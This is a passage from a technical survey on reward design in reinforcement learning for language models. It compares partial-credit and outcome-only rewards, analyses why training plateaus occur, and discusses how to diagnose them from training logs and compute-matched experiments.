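The fast algorithm works one time in eight, so training starts to favour it only when $\lambda$ passes 0.8. If $\lambda$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 steps, this takes 400 steps, and by then the model may have almost stopped trying the fast algorithm. Switching $\lambda$ all at once avoids the slow transition, but it has the same problem if the switch comes too late. If the switch comes before the model has produced any full solutions, outcome-only reward has nothing to reinforce.

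In robotics, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) also warns that the sudden change of reward in a hard switch could disrupt the agent's learned estimates of how valuable its actions are. GRPO is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't learn such estimates.

If no rollout in a GRPO group succeeds, however, annealing multiplies all the group's scores by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides by their standard deviation. Partial credit therefore keeps practically its full effect in these groups until $\lambda$ reaches 1, when it disappears at once. A developer can avoid this by normalising partial credit and the outcome separately, then reducing the weight of the normalised partial credit.

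Another approach makes partial credit depend on the results of the attempts instead of the training step. In the maze experiments, Sibling Rivalry's extra reward fades as more attempts reach the goal. *VeriGate* (2026) uses scores for individual reasoning steps only when the outcome rewards are uninformative, for example because every attempt fails. *ReCode* (2025) scores the reasoning only in programs that pass the tests. This prevents failed programs from being rewarded for good reasoning, but it also can't help a model find its first full solution.

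Switching partial credit on and off for each group might not protect an ambitious method. Suppose the developer uses pass rates only in groups without a full solution, and every group contains eight simple programs and eight attempts at the fast algorithm, where each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of success. About a third of the groups would have no full solution. The fast attempts would get a combined advantage of −8 in those groups and about +2.6 on average in the others, so training would still discourage the fast algorithm overall.

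### A switch that made little difference

Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on their mixed set of programming problems with pass-rate reward for the first 256 of 768 steps, then switched abruptly to outcome-only reward for the rest.

| Training reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Pass rate | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Pass rate, then outcome-only | 40.6% | 57.8% |

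The two-stage run finished with almost the same results as outcome-only training. The switch may have prevented the loss in pass@16 that came with rewarding pass rates throughout, although the 2.2-point difference is only about nine of the 403 test problems.

One reason for the contrast with HAS is that this model solved 2,702 of the 3,521 training problems at least once with outcome-only reward. Partial credit could therefore help as a bridge mainly on the remaining 23%, while on HAS it was needed for every problem.

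The problems in the mixed set also had less in common, so a success on one might not help much with the next. All HAS problems call for much the same method, so a success on one can help with the others, and the model made about 345,000 attempts at them during the 450 flat steps. In the mixed set, each problem came up about nine times after the switch, and the model made about 150 attempts at each. If the warm-up had raised the success rate on a hard problem from zero to one in 10,000, the model would have had only a 1.5% chance of solving it even once in those attempts.

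Timing is a less convincing explanation. Sun and colleagues switched when the pass rate had stopped improving, whereas Li and colleagues switched a third of the way through, but the remaining 512 steps were more than the model needed on HAS. The final results were also no worse than with outcome-only reward, which suggests that the warm-up didn't go on too long.

Solving a few more hard problems would also barely change an average over hundreds of test problems. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend separately tracking the problems that the starting model never solves. A better test of whether the result on HAS extends to ordinary programming would apply the two-stage schedule only to those problems, with far more attempts at each.

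### Comparing schedules

Among direct comparisons, the clearest gain from phasing out partial credit comes from video editing. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on four kinds of task in making film trailers. A judge model scored every turn, and the outcome reward depended on the finished work. The longest task, Fine Cut, required adding sound and transitions to a rough edit and took more than 60 turns on average.

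The turn scores had a weight of 0.5, which was either kept for all 50 updates or reduced to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Average score, all tasks | Fine Cut score | Unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome-only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores with a fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores phased out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

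When the weight on the turn scores was fixed, those scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model made more and more tool calls to inspect the footage and often ran out of its allowance before delivering anything. Phasing out the turn scores kept much of the extra inspection but let the model finish far more often. Zhao and colleagues normalised the turn scores separately from the outcome, so reducing the weight on the turn scores had an effect even when the outcomes in a group were identical.

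Most of the advantage of phasing out partial credit over outcome-only reward came from one task, Fine Cut. On the other three tasks, scores averaged 0.568 with phasing out and 0.559 with outcome-only reward. Zhao and colleagues also chose when to reduce the partial-credit weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. A developer working on a new task would have to do such a run first or choose the timing another way.

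Wang, Li and Cheng (2026), in *DHRCL*, tested an automatic rule for when to shift emphasis between rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B to write code with rewards for valid syntax, running without errors, passing tests and having a similar structure to a reference solution. They emphasised syntax first, then running without errors, and finally tests and structure, moving to the next stage when results on a separate set of problems stopped improving. The model trained this way averaged 50.3% across six benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for stages of fixed length and 49.1% for adding up all the rewards from the start. Results varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between seeds.

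This supports timing the stages by progress, but it doesn't test a bridge to outcome-only reward, because the pass rate kept its full weight in every stage. Pass-rate reward on its own also scored slightly higher than binary reward in the study, at 48.4% against 47.9%. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight, as did several earlier studies in which partial credit did better.

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025), Qwen3-4B solved 33% of grade-school problems whether training moved from a graded reward to a mostly binary one or the other way round. It solved 40% with the binary reward throughout and 28% with the graded one. The test used only 100 problems and one seed, so the gap between 33% and 40% could be due to chance. The graded reward also gave credit for fluent text and longer reasoning, which may have little to do with getting the right answer.

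The best schedule also varies across studies of other kinds of temporary help. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) trained models to answer questions using retrieved documents, and linear decay of the extra rewards was the worst option tested, apparently because the rewards faded too early. In *RHyVE* (2026), a hard switch gave the best final performance on a simulated robot task, though no method was best on every measure.

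*Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) phased out guidance from a teacher model for agents in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Average success was 68.3% when the guidance faded linearly over 20 steps, 59.6% over 40, 63.3% over 60 and 63.5% over 80. An adaptive schedule, which adjusted itself during training, did better than all four. A linear schedule set to end at about the same steps as the adaptive one reached only 63.9%, so the advantage didn't come just from stopping at the right time.

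## Whether a plateau is a local optimum or slow learning

Phasing out partial credit can end a plateau only if training can still escape it, which depends on why the score stopped rising. Four different causes produce the same flat curve. The policy may be at a local optimum, where no small change raises the average reward. It may be near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but some combination of changes would still raise the reward. The exact gradient may point towards full solutions, but the sampled rollouts provide none of that signal. Or the policy may already be the best the model can achieve with its present skills.

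### Four causes in one problem

The ten-test problem can produce each of them. Suppose the policy tries the fast algorithm with probability $h$, and each try succeeds with probability $p$. A failed try passes two tests and the simple program passes eight, so the average rewards are

$$V_{\text{pass}} = 0.8 + h(0.8p - 0.6), \qquad V_{\text{outcome}} = hp$$

Under pass-rate reward, a policy that never tries the fast algorithm, but would succeed with probability $p = 0.3$ if it did, is at a local optimum. Trying the algorithm slightly more often lowers the average reward, and raising $p$ alone changes nothing because the policy never uses it. The policy is stuck there even though always trying and always succeeding would earn 1. If something caps $p$ at 0.5, however, this policy is the best available, because fast attempts could never average more than 0.6.

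Outcome-only reward removes this local optimum, because trying the fast algorithm more often increases the reward whenever $p$ is above zero. The point where $h$ and $p$ are both zero is still a saddle point, since changing either one alone does nothing but raising both increases the reward. At $h = p = 0.01$ the slope in each direction is only 0.01, so training moves away slowly. Sampling makes this worse, since 85% of groups of sixteen would contain no attempt at the fast algorithm.

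| Cause of the plateau | Would the exact gradient lead out? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimum | No | The reward, or a large jump in behaviour |
| Saddle point | Yes, slowly | Training time, or the starting policy |
| No gradient from samples | Yes, but the estimate is zero | The rollouts |
| Best policy within current ability | No better policy is in reach | The model's skills, or the reward |

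### How long a softmax policy takes to escape

If every output has its own logit, the case in the first row of the table can't occur. Moving probability from any other output to the best one always raises the average reward, so the gradient for the best output's logit is always positive. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that with exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the best possible reward after $t$ steps is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability of the best output at any point in training. If $c$ is 0.001, this bound is no lower than 1, the largest possible shortfall, for the first million steps.

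Their example has three outputs with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst output starts with a probability of 94%. If the best starts at 5% and the middle one at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the middle output and takes more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

A smaller case shows where the time goes. Suppose the bad outputs have disappeared, leaving a partial solution and a full one whose reward is higher by $\Delta$. If the full solution has probability $p$, its logit grows at a rate of $\Delta p(1-p)$ and the partial solution's logit falls at the same rate. The probability therefore changes at the rate

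$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\Delta\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

The table gives the approximate number of steps, at a learning rate of 1, for the full solution to reach 50%.

| Starting probability | Partial solution earns 0.8 | Partial solution earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 510 |
| 0.01% | 25,000 | 5,000 |

Cutting the partial reward to zero makes escape five times faster, while making the full solution ten times rarer makes escape about ten times slower. In the run that takes 2,500 steps, nearly 90% of the steps pass before the full solution reaches 1%. The curve looks flat and then jumps, much as the full-pass rate did on the HAS problems in DELTA. In their paper on the softmax gravity well, Mei and colleagues prove that such waits can be unavoidable, because escape from some starting policies takes at least a constant divided by the product of $\Delta$ and the best output's starting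 probability. They also ran 20 random starts with six outputs. The bad starts looked stuck at local optima but eventually converged, after many orders of magnitude more steps.

Escape times of this kind grow exponentially with the partial solution's lead in logits, since each extra unit makes the full solution about 2.7 times rarer. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that learning can take much longer in tasks with many steps, even without a bad start. In its chain of states, the right action in one state depends on what the policy does in later ones. Even with exact gradients and a policy that starts out uniform, the time to learn each main state is at least roughly the time for the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state took 1,000 steps, the state two places later would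 take at least about 32,000, and the one two places after that 5.6 million. The chain was constructed as a worst case, so we can't infer from it how often real agents face such delays.

Outputs share parameters in a neural network, so the guarantee no longer holds. Shang and colleagues' theorem shows that some starting policies never get past the partial solution's reward. But training can still find the best output when parameters are shared. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives an example where this happens with four outputs and only two parameters, although the features can't represent the rewards exactly. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) also proves convergence to the best policy in a setting with linear features. In theory, a language model's plateau could therefore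 be either a local optimum or slow learning, and a flat curve can't show which.

Switching the reward late also leaves more learning to undo. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trained a policy with two actions for $n$ steps and then swapped the rewards. They prove that a softmax policy gradient needs at least $n$ steps to undo what it has learned. An update that directly raises the log-probability of the currently better action needs at most $2 + \log(1 + 2n)$ steps at a learning rate of 1, or about 10 when $n$ is 1,000. But that update requires identifying the better action, and a model that has never sampled a full solution has not observed the reward that would identify it.

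### A proposed way out of the corner

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* proposes a change to the update that leaves the reward alone. It multiplies each output's term in the gradient by

$$w(y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{-A(y)\,\log \pi(y)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\eta$ is a temperature. Rare outputs with a positive advantage keep most of their weight, while rare outputs with a negative advantage lose nearly all of it. Suppose the partial solution dominates and the temperature is 1. A full solution with a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.80, whereas an equally rare bad output with an advantage of −1.8 gets about 0.000004. Bad outputs can then no longer help the partial solution grow.

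In a simulation with three outputs, the second-best output started with a probability of 94%. As the researchers narrowed the reward gap $\Delta$ between it and the best output from 0.5 to 0.01, the escape time rose faster than in proportion to $1/\Delta$ with the ordinary gradient and roughly in proportion with the new one. The proven bound on escape time is logarithmic in the ratio of the partial solution's probability to the full solution's. But it also divides by the total probability of everything except the partial solution, which is tiny when the model almost always produces the partial solution. The two-output case above has no bad outputs to suppress, so the full solution would recover no faster with the new gradient than with the ordinary one.

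The fix can create a trap when states share parameters. In the paper's counterexample, an action is worth +10 in one state and −100 in another, and a single parameter controls its probability in both. The ordinary gradient correctly drives that probability to zero. The limiting version of the fix, which keeps only positive advantages, settles at a probability of 1/11, for an average loss of about 4. The trap didn't appear in a test on handwritten digits, where a neural network first learned to give one wrong answer for every image. After retraining with the fix, the network's error was about the same however long that first stage had lasted, while retraining with the ordinary gradient gave worse results after a longer first stage.

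### Easy requirements first, hard ones much later

A saddle point can also arise because a policy is learning two things at once. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied a policy that faces two situations, each with its own correct action. Each situation has its own parameter, and a shared one favours the same action in both, so raising it helps in one situation and hurts in the other. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of acting correctly, and let $g_k = J_k(1-J_k)$. Following the exact gradient of $J_1 + J_2$ gives

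$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = g_1(2g_1 - g_2), \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = g_2(2g_2 - g_1)$$

The factor $g_k$ is small when the policy rarely succeeds at a skill, because it has few successes to learn from, and when the policy has mastered the skill. If $g_1$ is more than twice $g_2$, the first skill improves while the second gets worse. Schaul and colleagues call the region where this happens a winner-take-all region.

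Suppose the first skill starts at 30% and the second at 5%. In the model, the second falls to about 1.1% and begins to recover only when the first has reached about 98%. By then the policy is near the saddle point where $J_1 = 1$ and $J_2 = 0$. The second skill reaches 50% after about 110 units of time, compared with about 12 if the policy had trained on it alone. Both skills carry the same reward in this example, and more than doubling the reward for the second would have prevented its initial decline.

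Plateaus get longer as the number of skills grows. In runs with eight skills, the policy typically learned about three before its first plateau and then learned the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last. Schaul and colleagues suggest that this is because the skills learned last have spent the most time losing probability to the others. Another reason may be that the policy has to learn them without disturbing what it has already learned. Supervised training on the correct actions produces no such plateaus, even with the same shared parameter, because its gradient doesn't shrink when a skill is rare.

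Partial credit fits this description closely because the average pass rate is the mean of the separate probabilities of passing each test, which makes pass-rate reward a sum of components like $J_1 + J_2$. If the easy and hard tests require different code, ray interference predicts that a model will learn the easy ones first and the hard ones much later. That could be why Qwen3-1.7B learned the opening verb but not the alphabet rule, in which case its plateau was a period of very slow learning rather than a permanent stop. The prediction fails where two tests require the same code, because progress on one should help with the other.

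The effect can occur without partial credit, because the problems in a training set can compete in the same way. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with outcome-only reward on mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. Adding 256 easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the share of hard problems solved then levelled off below that reached by training on hard problems alone. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem greatly delayed learning of the hard one, while a related problem that was equally easy delayed it less. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also finds that learning concentrates on problems a model can already solve, and proposes training only on problems with low success rates.

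But easy problems can help if the steps in difficulty are small. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a one-layer transformer that learns to chain simple operations, with a reward only for the final result. When the training problems jump from short chains to much longer ones, the model masters the short ones but stays near zero on the long ones for a long time, then improves abruptly. If each length is only a few times the one before, these plateaus are much shorter. During a long plateau, training on the short problems keeps sharpening the attention pattern required for the long ones, so the model is improving even though its success rate doesn't show it. All the chains use one skill, unlike Qu and colleagues' mixed problems, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

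### When sixteen programs get the same score

The results so far mostly assume exact gradients. GRPO estimates the gradient from a group of sampled programs, and late in a plateau the programs within most groups perform alike. If all sixteen programs in a group pass the same eight tests, every advantage is zero. The advantages would also be zero under any other reward that depends only on the test results, including outcome-only reward.

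If one of the sixteen passes all ten tests instead, its advantage is 3.87, the same as under binary reward, because GRPO's division cancels the size of the gap. More generally, if a group contains only two different scores and $k$ of its $G$ rollouts have the higher one, each of those gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

The model is held back because groups rarely contain a full solution. At a success rate of 0.001, only 1.6% of groups of sixteen contain one. If training returns to the problem 14 times, as in Li and colleagues' comparison of pass-rate and outcome-only reward, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 20%.

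Without the division by the standard deviation, changing the reward has slightly more effect. Moving from pass-rate to outcome-only reward widens the reward gap from 0.2 to 1, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate on that problem by five. In groups without a success, the change can at most stop partial credit from making the full solution even rarer.

Scoring each program against a fixed reference would produce an update even when all the scores tie. With a reference of 1, every simple program would get −0.2. But subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, so on average these updates add only noise. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2022) shows that even this noise fades near a corner, where the policy almost always makes the same choice. The paper proposes an estimator that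 can leave the corner using random variation in the reward, but a fixed test suite that always gives the simple program 0.8 doesn't provide this variation.

Random variation that does reach the score can also cause problems. A simple program that finishes one large test just in time gets +3.87 in an otherwise tied group, just as a lucky full pass does. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of problem near the end of training, when a model solves almost everything. Small errors in the checker can then dominate the remaining gradient, and learning levels off at a noise floor.

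A new reward can restart learning in tied groups if it gives the tied answers different scores. For example, tests with medium-sized inputs might separate a moderately slow program from a very slow one. This would give the model a gradient again, but the model might only learn to write a better-tuned version of the wrong algorithm.

Otherwise the model needs more full solutions to learn from. At a success rate of 0.001, a group would need about 700 rollouts to have an even chance of containing one. Encouraging randomness takes less compute and in theory speeds up convergence considerably, but when Qu and colleagues added a bonus for it, the model's outputs became increasingly random and it solved no more of the hard problems. Training directly for pass@k didn't help either. The model did improve when they gave it the opening of a written solution, just long enough for at least one attempt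 to succeed, and trained it on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. It then solved more of the hard problems even without the opening.

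## Telling the explanations apart from training records

A developer who sees a flat full-pass rate could sample more programs, change the reward, supply correct solutions or wait. The right choice depends on why the rate is flat, but the average reward follows much the same curve whatever the cause. Finding the cause requires a fuller record of the run and usually an experiment.

### What to record

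The same plot should show both the average partial score and the full-pass rate. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gave partial credit for programs that built but failed verification, and notes that its reward curve thus measures general progress rather than verified correctness. The reward on held-out problems peaked at 0.581 at step 430, and the training and held-out rewards later diverged. Both measures should therefore cover held-out problems as well as training problems.

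An average over problems can also mislead. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed their hard graph-search task with an equal number of easier graphs, and in two of the mixtures the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model had learned only the easy half. A histogram of scores for each problem would show this. Results for each requirement are just as useful. If following each of two rules earns 0.5, an average of 0.5 could mean that the model always follows just one of them or that it follows each half the time. Shang and colleagues could tell which rule was missing because they tracked both.

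The log should separately count tied groups in which all attempts failed, all solved the problem, or all got the same partial score. *What Broke & Why* describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with binary reward. In about 70% of its steps, every group failed, so the reward and loss were exactly zero. The team had drafted the order to stop the run before they noticed that the average reward in the remaining steps was a healthy 0.48.

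Pass@k for full solutions must be measured before training starts, with a large $k$. If the average full-pass rate is 0.1%, pass@128 is about 12% when every problem has that success rate, but 0.1% when the model always solves one problem in a thousand and never solves the others.

Output diversity is harder to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) logged approximate entropy, a measure of how random the model's word choices are. Entropy fell when agents earned partial credit for overlapping words and stayed high when only exact answers counted. The exact-answer runs also had the smallest gradients, so high entropy may only mean the model is learning little. Counting the different methods in the programs a model writes for a problem is a better way to tell whether it is still exploring.

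The last quantity is how often the model attempts the complete task, and what those attempts score on average. For code, a person or a judge model has to decide which programs count as attempts. For an agent, one can at least check the log to see whether it submitted anything. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted 1.5 points when an agent never submitted, because a model might stop submitting once it learned that most attempts score near zero.

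### What each explanation predicts

The mechanisms behind the four explanations imply different patterns in these records, although real runs will fit them less neatly.

| Quantity | Dynamics trap | Overpaid partial work | Misleading score | Plain inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-pass rate | Above zero at first, then falls | Falls as attempts become rarer | Changes little | Zero throughout |
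| Scores on one problem | Gather at a common partial solution | Gather at the safe score | Vary, with wrong methods often on top | Stop short of the same requirement |
| Success on each requirement | Easy ones rise, hard ones stay rare or fall | Those that put other credit at risk fall | Those that a wrong method can meet rise | One stays at zero |
| Tied groups | Increase | Increase | May stay uncommon | Increase once the model has learned the rest |
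| Pass@k at large $k$ | Starts above zero and falls | Starts above zero and falls | Changes little | Zero before and after |
| Diversity of methods | Falls | Falls | May stay high | May be high or low |
| Attempts at the full task | Become rarer even if they score as well as partial work | Become rarer and score less than partial work | Continue, often with the wrong method | Continue and fail |

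Only the last row clearly separates a dynamics trap from excessive reward for partial work. In the ten-test problem, telling them apart requires checking whether attempts at the fast algorithm average less than the simple program's reward of 0.8.

To find out whether the scores are misleading, someone has to read a sample of failed programs, run tests that the reward doesn't use, or measure how an update affects a known solution, as Li and colleagues did. Statistics based only on the scores can't show this.

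The explanations can also be true together. A score of 0.2 for a fast but buggy program discourages ambitious attempts, and it is also misleading if the bug takes one line to fix.

### An invented log

The figures below are invented. A model trains for 500 steps on 1,000 problems like the ten-test one, each with eight easy tests and two hard ones. Each step uses 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, so a full-pass rate of 0.1% is about one correct program per step.

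| Quantity | Steps 1–100 | Steps 401–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average partial score | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Full-pass rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Success on each easy test | 49% | 98% |
| Success on each hard test | 4% | 0.5% |
| Tied groups | 3% | 75% |
| Programs that try the fast algorithm | 20% | 2% |
| Tries that pass every test | 0.5% | 5% |
| Average score of a try | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Problems solved at least once | 60 | 12 |

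The top two rows alone are consistent with all four explanations. Even inability would fit if all the full passes came from a few easy problems.

The other rows show that the full-pass rate is flat because two large changes cancel out. The model tries the fast algorithm a tenth as often, but succeeds ten times as often when it does. The successes also come from fewer problems. If every problem had a 0.1% success rate, about 97 would have at least one success in 100 steps, but only 12 do.

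The model solved 60 problems early on and now solves far fewer of them, so inability is not a plausible explanation. Excessive reward for partial work is enough to explain the decline, since an attempt at a full solution averages 0.24 and the simple program gets 0.8. But a dynamics trap may have contributed while correct programs were rare and simple ones common. The score may also be misleading, depending on how close the failed attempts are to working.

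All four explanations are still possible for the other 940 or so problems. The model attempted each one about 100 times in the last 100 steps, and a problem with a 3% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of no successes in that many attempts.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

The costs in this table refer to the invented run.

| Experiment | If full solutions appear or increase | If they don't | Cost |
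|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 3,000 programs per problem without training | They are rare but within reach | The success rate is probably below 0.1% | As many rollouts as 59 training steps, for 20 problems |
| Switch to outcome-only reward at the plateau | Partial credit was holding the model back | Successes are too rare, or the wait was too short | Two runs from the same checkpoint, one with the old reward |
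| Add a few correct solutions to the groups | The model lacked successes to learn from | It can't learn from these solutions, perhaps through inability | Solutions from people or a stronger model |
| Train on the missing requirement alone | The model can learn it, so the reward or the combination is at fault | Inability becomes more likely | A run for the requirement and another to recombine it with the rest |
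| Change the weights from the start | Partial credit was too high or attracted the model too early | Other causes are more likely, if the run had successes to learn from | A full run for each set of weights, with repeats |

Sampling is the best place to start because it doesn't change the model. Sampling from both the starting model and the model at the plateau is most informative. If only the starting model solves a problem, training has made the solution rarer. If neither does, switching to outcome-only reward is unlikely to help on that problem.

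Testing a switch to outcome-only reward at the plateau requires a comparison run that keeps the old reward, since full solutions might have increased anyway. The test also has to run long enough. Sun and colleagues' model took about 450 steps to jump, so stopping at 200 would have led to the wrong conclusion. Even a clear improvement doesn't show whether the plateau came from a trap in the training dynamics or from too much reward for partial work, because outcome-only reward removes both.

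One way to separate those two explanations is to let the model submit two programs and score only the better one. The model can then submit the simple program alongside an ambitious one, so a failed attempt at a full solution doesn't lower its score. If full solutions become more common, the reward for partial work was probably too high. If the model could solve the task at the start and still stalls, a dynamics trap is more likely. Ma and colleagues' agents work under a similar rule. An agent may submit several times, and only its best score in the episode counts.

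Their reward also shows why developers should try alternatives besides outcome-only reward. It gives an honest partial proof between 0 and 1, and adds a bonus of 2 for a complete one. In the ten-test problem, that bonus would lower the success rate at which trying the fast algorithm is worthwhile from 75% to about 21%. On a benchmark of verified programs, their model improved from 66.1% to 93.5% with this reward, but only to 71.0% with binary reward. If they had compared only binary reward with no training, they might have attributed the small gain to the model's limited ability.

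A model may fail to improve from training on correct solutions for reasons other than inability. In the same study, supervised training on reference proofs left the model at 53.2%, below its starting score. If a model does seem to improve, it may have only memorised the solutions it was given, so the test is whether it can solve held-out problems without help.

Training on a missing requirement works best when the requirement is a separate skill. Ma and colleagues found that their models were much weaker at writing proofs than code, so they trained one model only to add proofs to correct programs. They then froze this model and used it to repair the main model's submissions. This raised the success rate from 88.7% to 93.5% on the verified programs and from 87.5% to 100% on tasks drawn from real software projects. Some submissions evidently contained good code with an inadequate proof.

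A failure on a simplified task is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned a strategy that doesn't work on the full task. Prakash and Buvanesh's hard graphs had ten branches of ten nodes each. A model trained on a mixture that included graphs with five branches of five nodes succeeded on the hard graphs. When the mixture instead included graphs with two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten.

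Experiments that change the weights need several repeats, since identical runs can end as differently as Shang and colleagues' did under all-or-nothing reward.

### Automatic warnings

Some of these checks can run automatically. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rewards for small agents in grid worlds. They then ran a short training trial and sent any warnings back to the language model for a revision. One rule flags a run if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. Another flags weak shaping if both are below 0.1. A third flags a possible local optimum if success has improved by less than 5% after more than 1,000 episodes.

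The first rule fits a case where the reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The invented log would trigger the same warning, but so would any partial-credit plateau with an average above 0.5, whatever its cause.

The warnings also depend heavily on their settings. On a navigation task called KeyCorridor, removing the first rule raised success from 71% to 100% in a test with three seeds, apparently because false alarms had led the language model to make good rewards worse. The local-optimum rule never fired in the standard trials, which lasted only 500 episodes. Much of the benefit came from general advice. On KeyCorridor, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time when the language model was given only the trial's numbers, 70.7% when it was also given a fixed list of common reward failures, and 86.7% with warnings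 about the particular run. The last two results are too variable to tell apart.

### Comparing runs at equal cost

An experiment can look successful merely because it used more computation. Training with groups of 700 uses about 44 times as many rollouts per update as training with groups of 16, so a plot of accuracy against updates would exaggerate the benefit of larger groups.

Singh and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, with 1,668 runs on six models. Their main dense reward is a form of progress reward for mathematics. To compute it, they cut each solution at five points and estimate the chance of success at each cut from four sampled continuations. The table compares this reward with outcome-only GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

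| What the runs had in common | Accuracy of the dense reward relative to outcome-only |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

The ranking reverses because the continuations account for 91% of the tokens that the dense reward uses. With the same budget of 12.25 million tokens, outcome-only training made 584 updates and dense-reward training made 50. Versions of the dense reward that used fewer tokens trailed outcome-only training by less. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues gave four dense-reward variants as much training time as outcome-only GRPO, and none beat it.

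They also checked whether a gradient test that takes little compute could have predicted these results. The test measures how well a reward's update matches an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy, allowing for noise, and divides the result by the tokens used. For the forecast, they assumed that a reward with half the score on this test would need twice as many tokens to reach the same accuracy.

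| Continuations per cut | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 31.9% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 26.3% |

The test ranked the three versions correctly but overestimated each of them, as well as two rewards that replaced the continuations with a learned prediction. Averaged over training, the errors for the five rewards were between 0.8 and 1.8 points, about as large as the gains a developer would hope to detect. The test is based on one ideally sized step from the starting model, while training takes many steps of a fixed size as the model changes.

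These experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the size of the reversal doesn't carry over to pass-rate reward, which needs no continuations. Compute and time per update can still differ if one reward leads to longer outputs or more tool calls, or if binary scoring stops at the first failed test. Plotting results against tokens and training time as well as updates would show these differences. When runs use about the same compute and time per update, the choice of axis may matter little. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same general pattern whether it fitted its curves to training steps or GPU-hours.

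An early lead can shrink even when both methods have the same token budget. Singh and colleagues tried choosing problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this approach led the ordinary method by 2.6 points after three-sixteenths of the token budget, but by only 0.8 at the end. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the ordinary method's learning rate gave about the same benefit as choosing problems this way. The early advantage of pass-rate reward in Li and colleagues' main run could likewise come from faster learning rather than access to harder problems.

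Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate speed from final performance by fitting a curve to accuracy on held-out problems:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used so far, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Some methods that led when little computation was used had lower ceilings. Factors other than the reward can also limit a run. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

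The fit is much less useful during a plateau that comes before most of the learning. When $C$ is far below $C_{\text{mid}}$, the gain is approximately $(A-R_0)(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$. With $B = 1$, a run that will gain 20 points with its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours starts out almost exactly like one that will gain 40 points with its midpoint at 20,000. Khatri and colleagues leave out the earliest part of training because it makes the fits unstable, but on Sun and colleagues' factory problems, the flat early part was the only data available to fit until shortly before the jump.

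## Whether a plateau is acceptable or conceals a limit on capability

Some plateaus aren't worth fixing. Someone who runs the simple program from the ten-test problem only on small inputs may never notice that it fails two tests. The plateau matters much more to a developer who wants to keep improving the model, or an evaluator who treats the low full-pass rate as a measure of what the model can do.

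### Satisficing without a threshold

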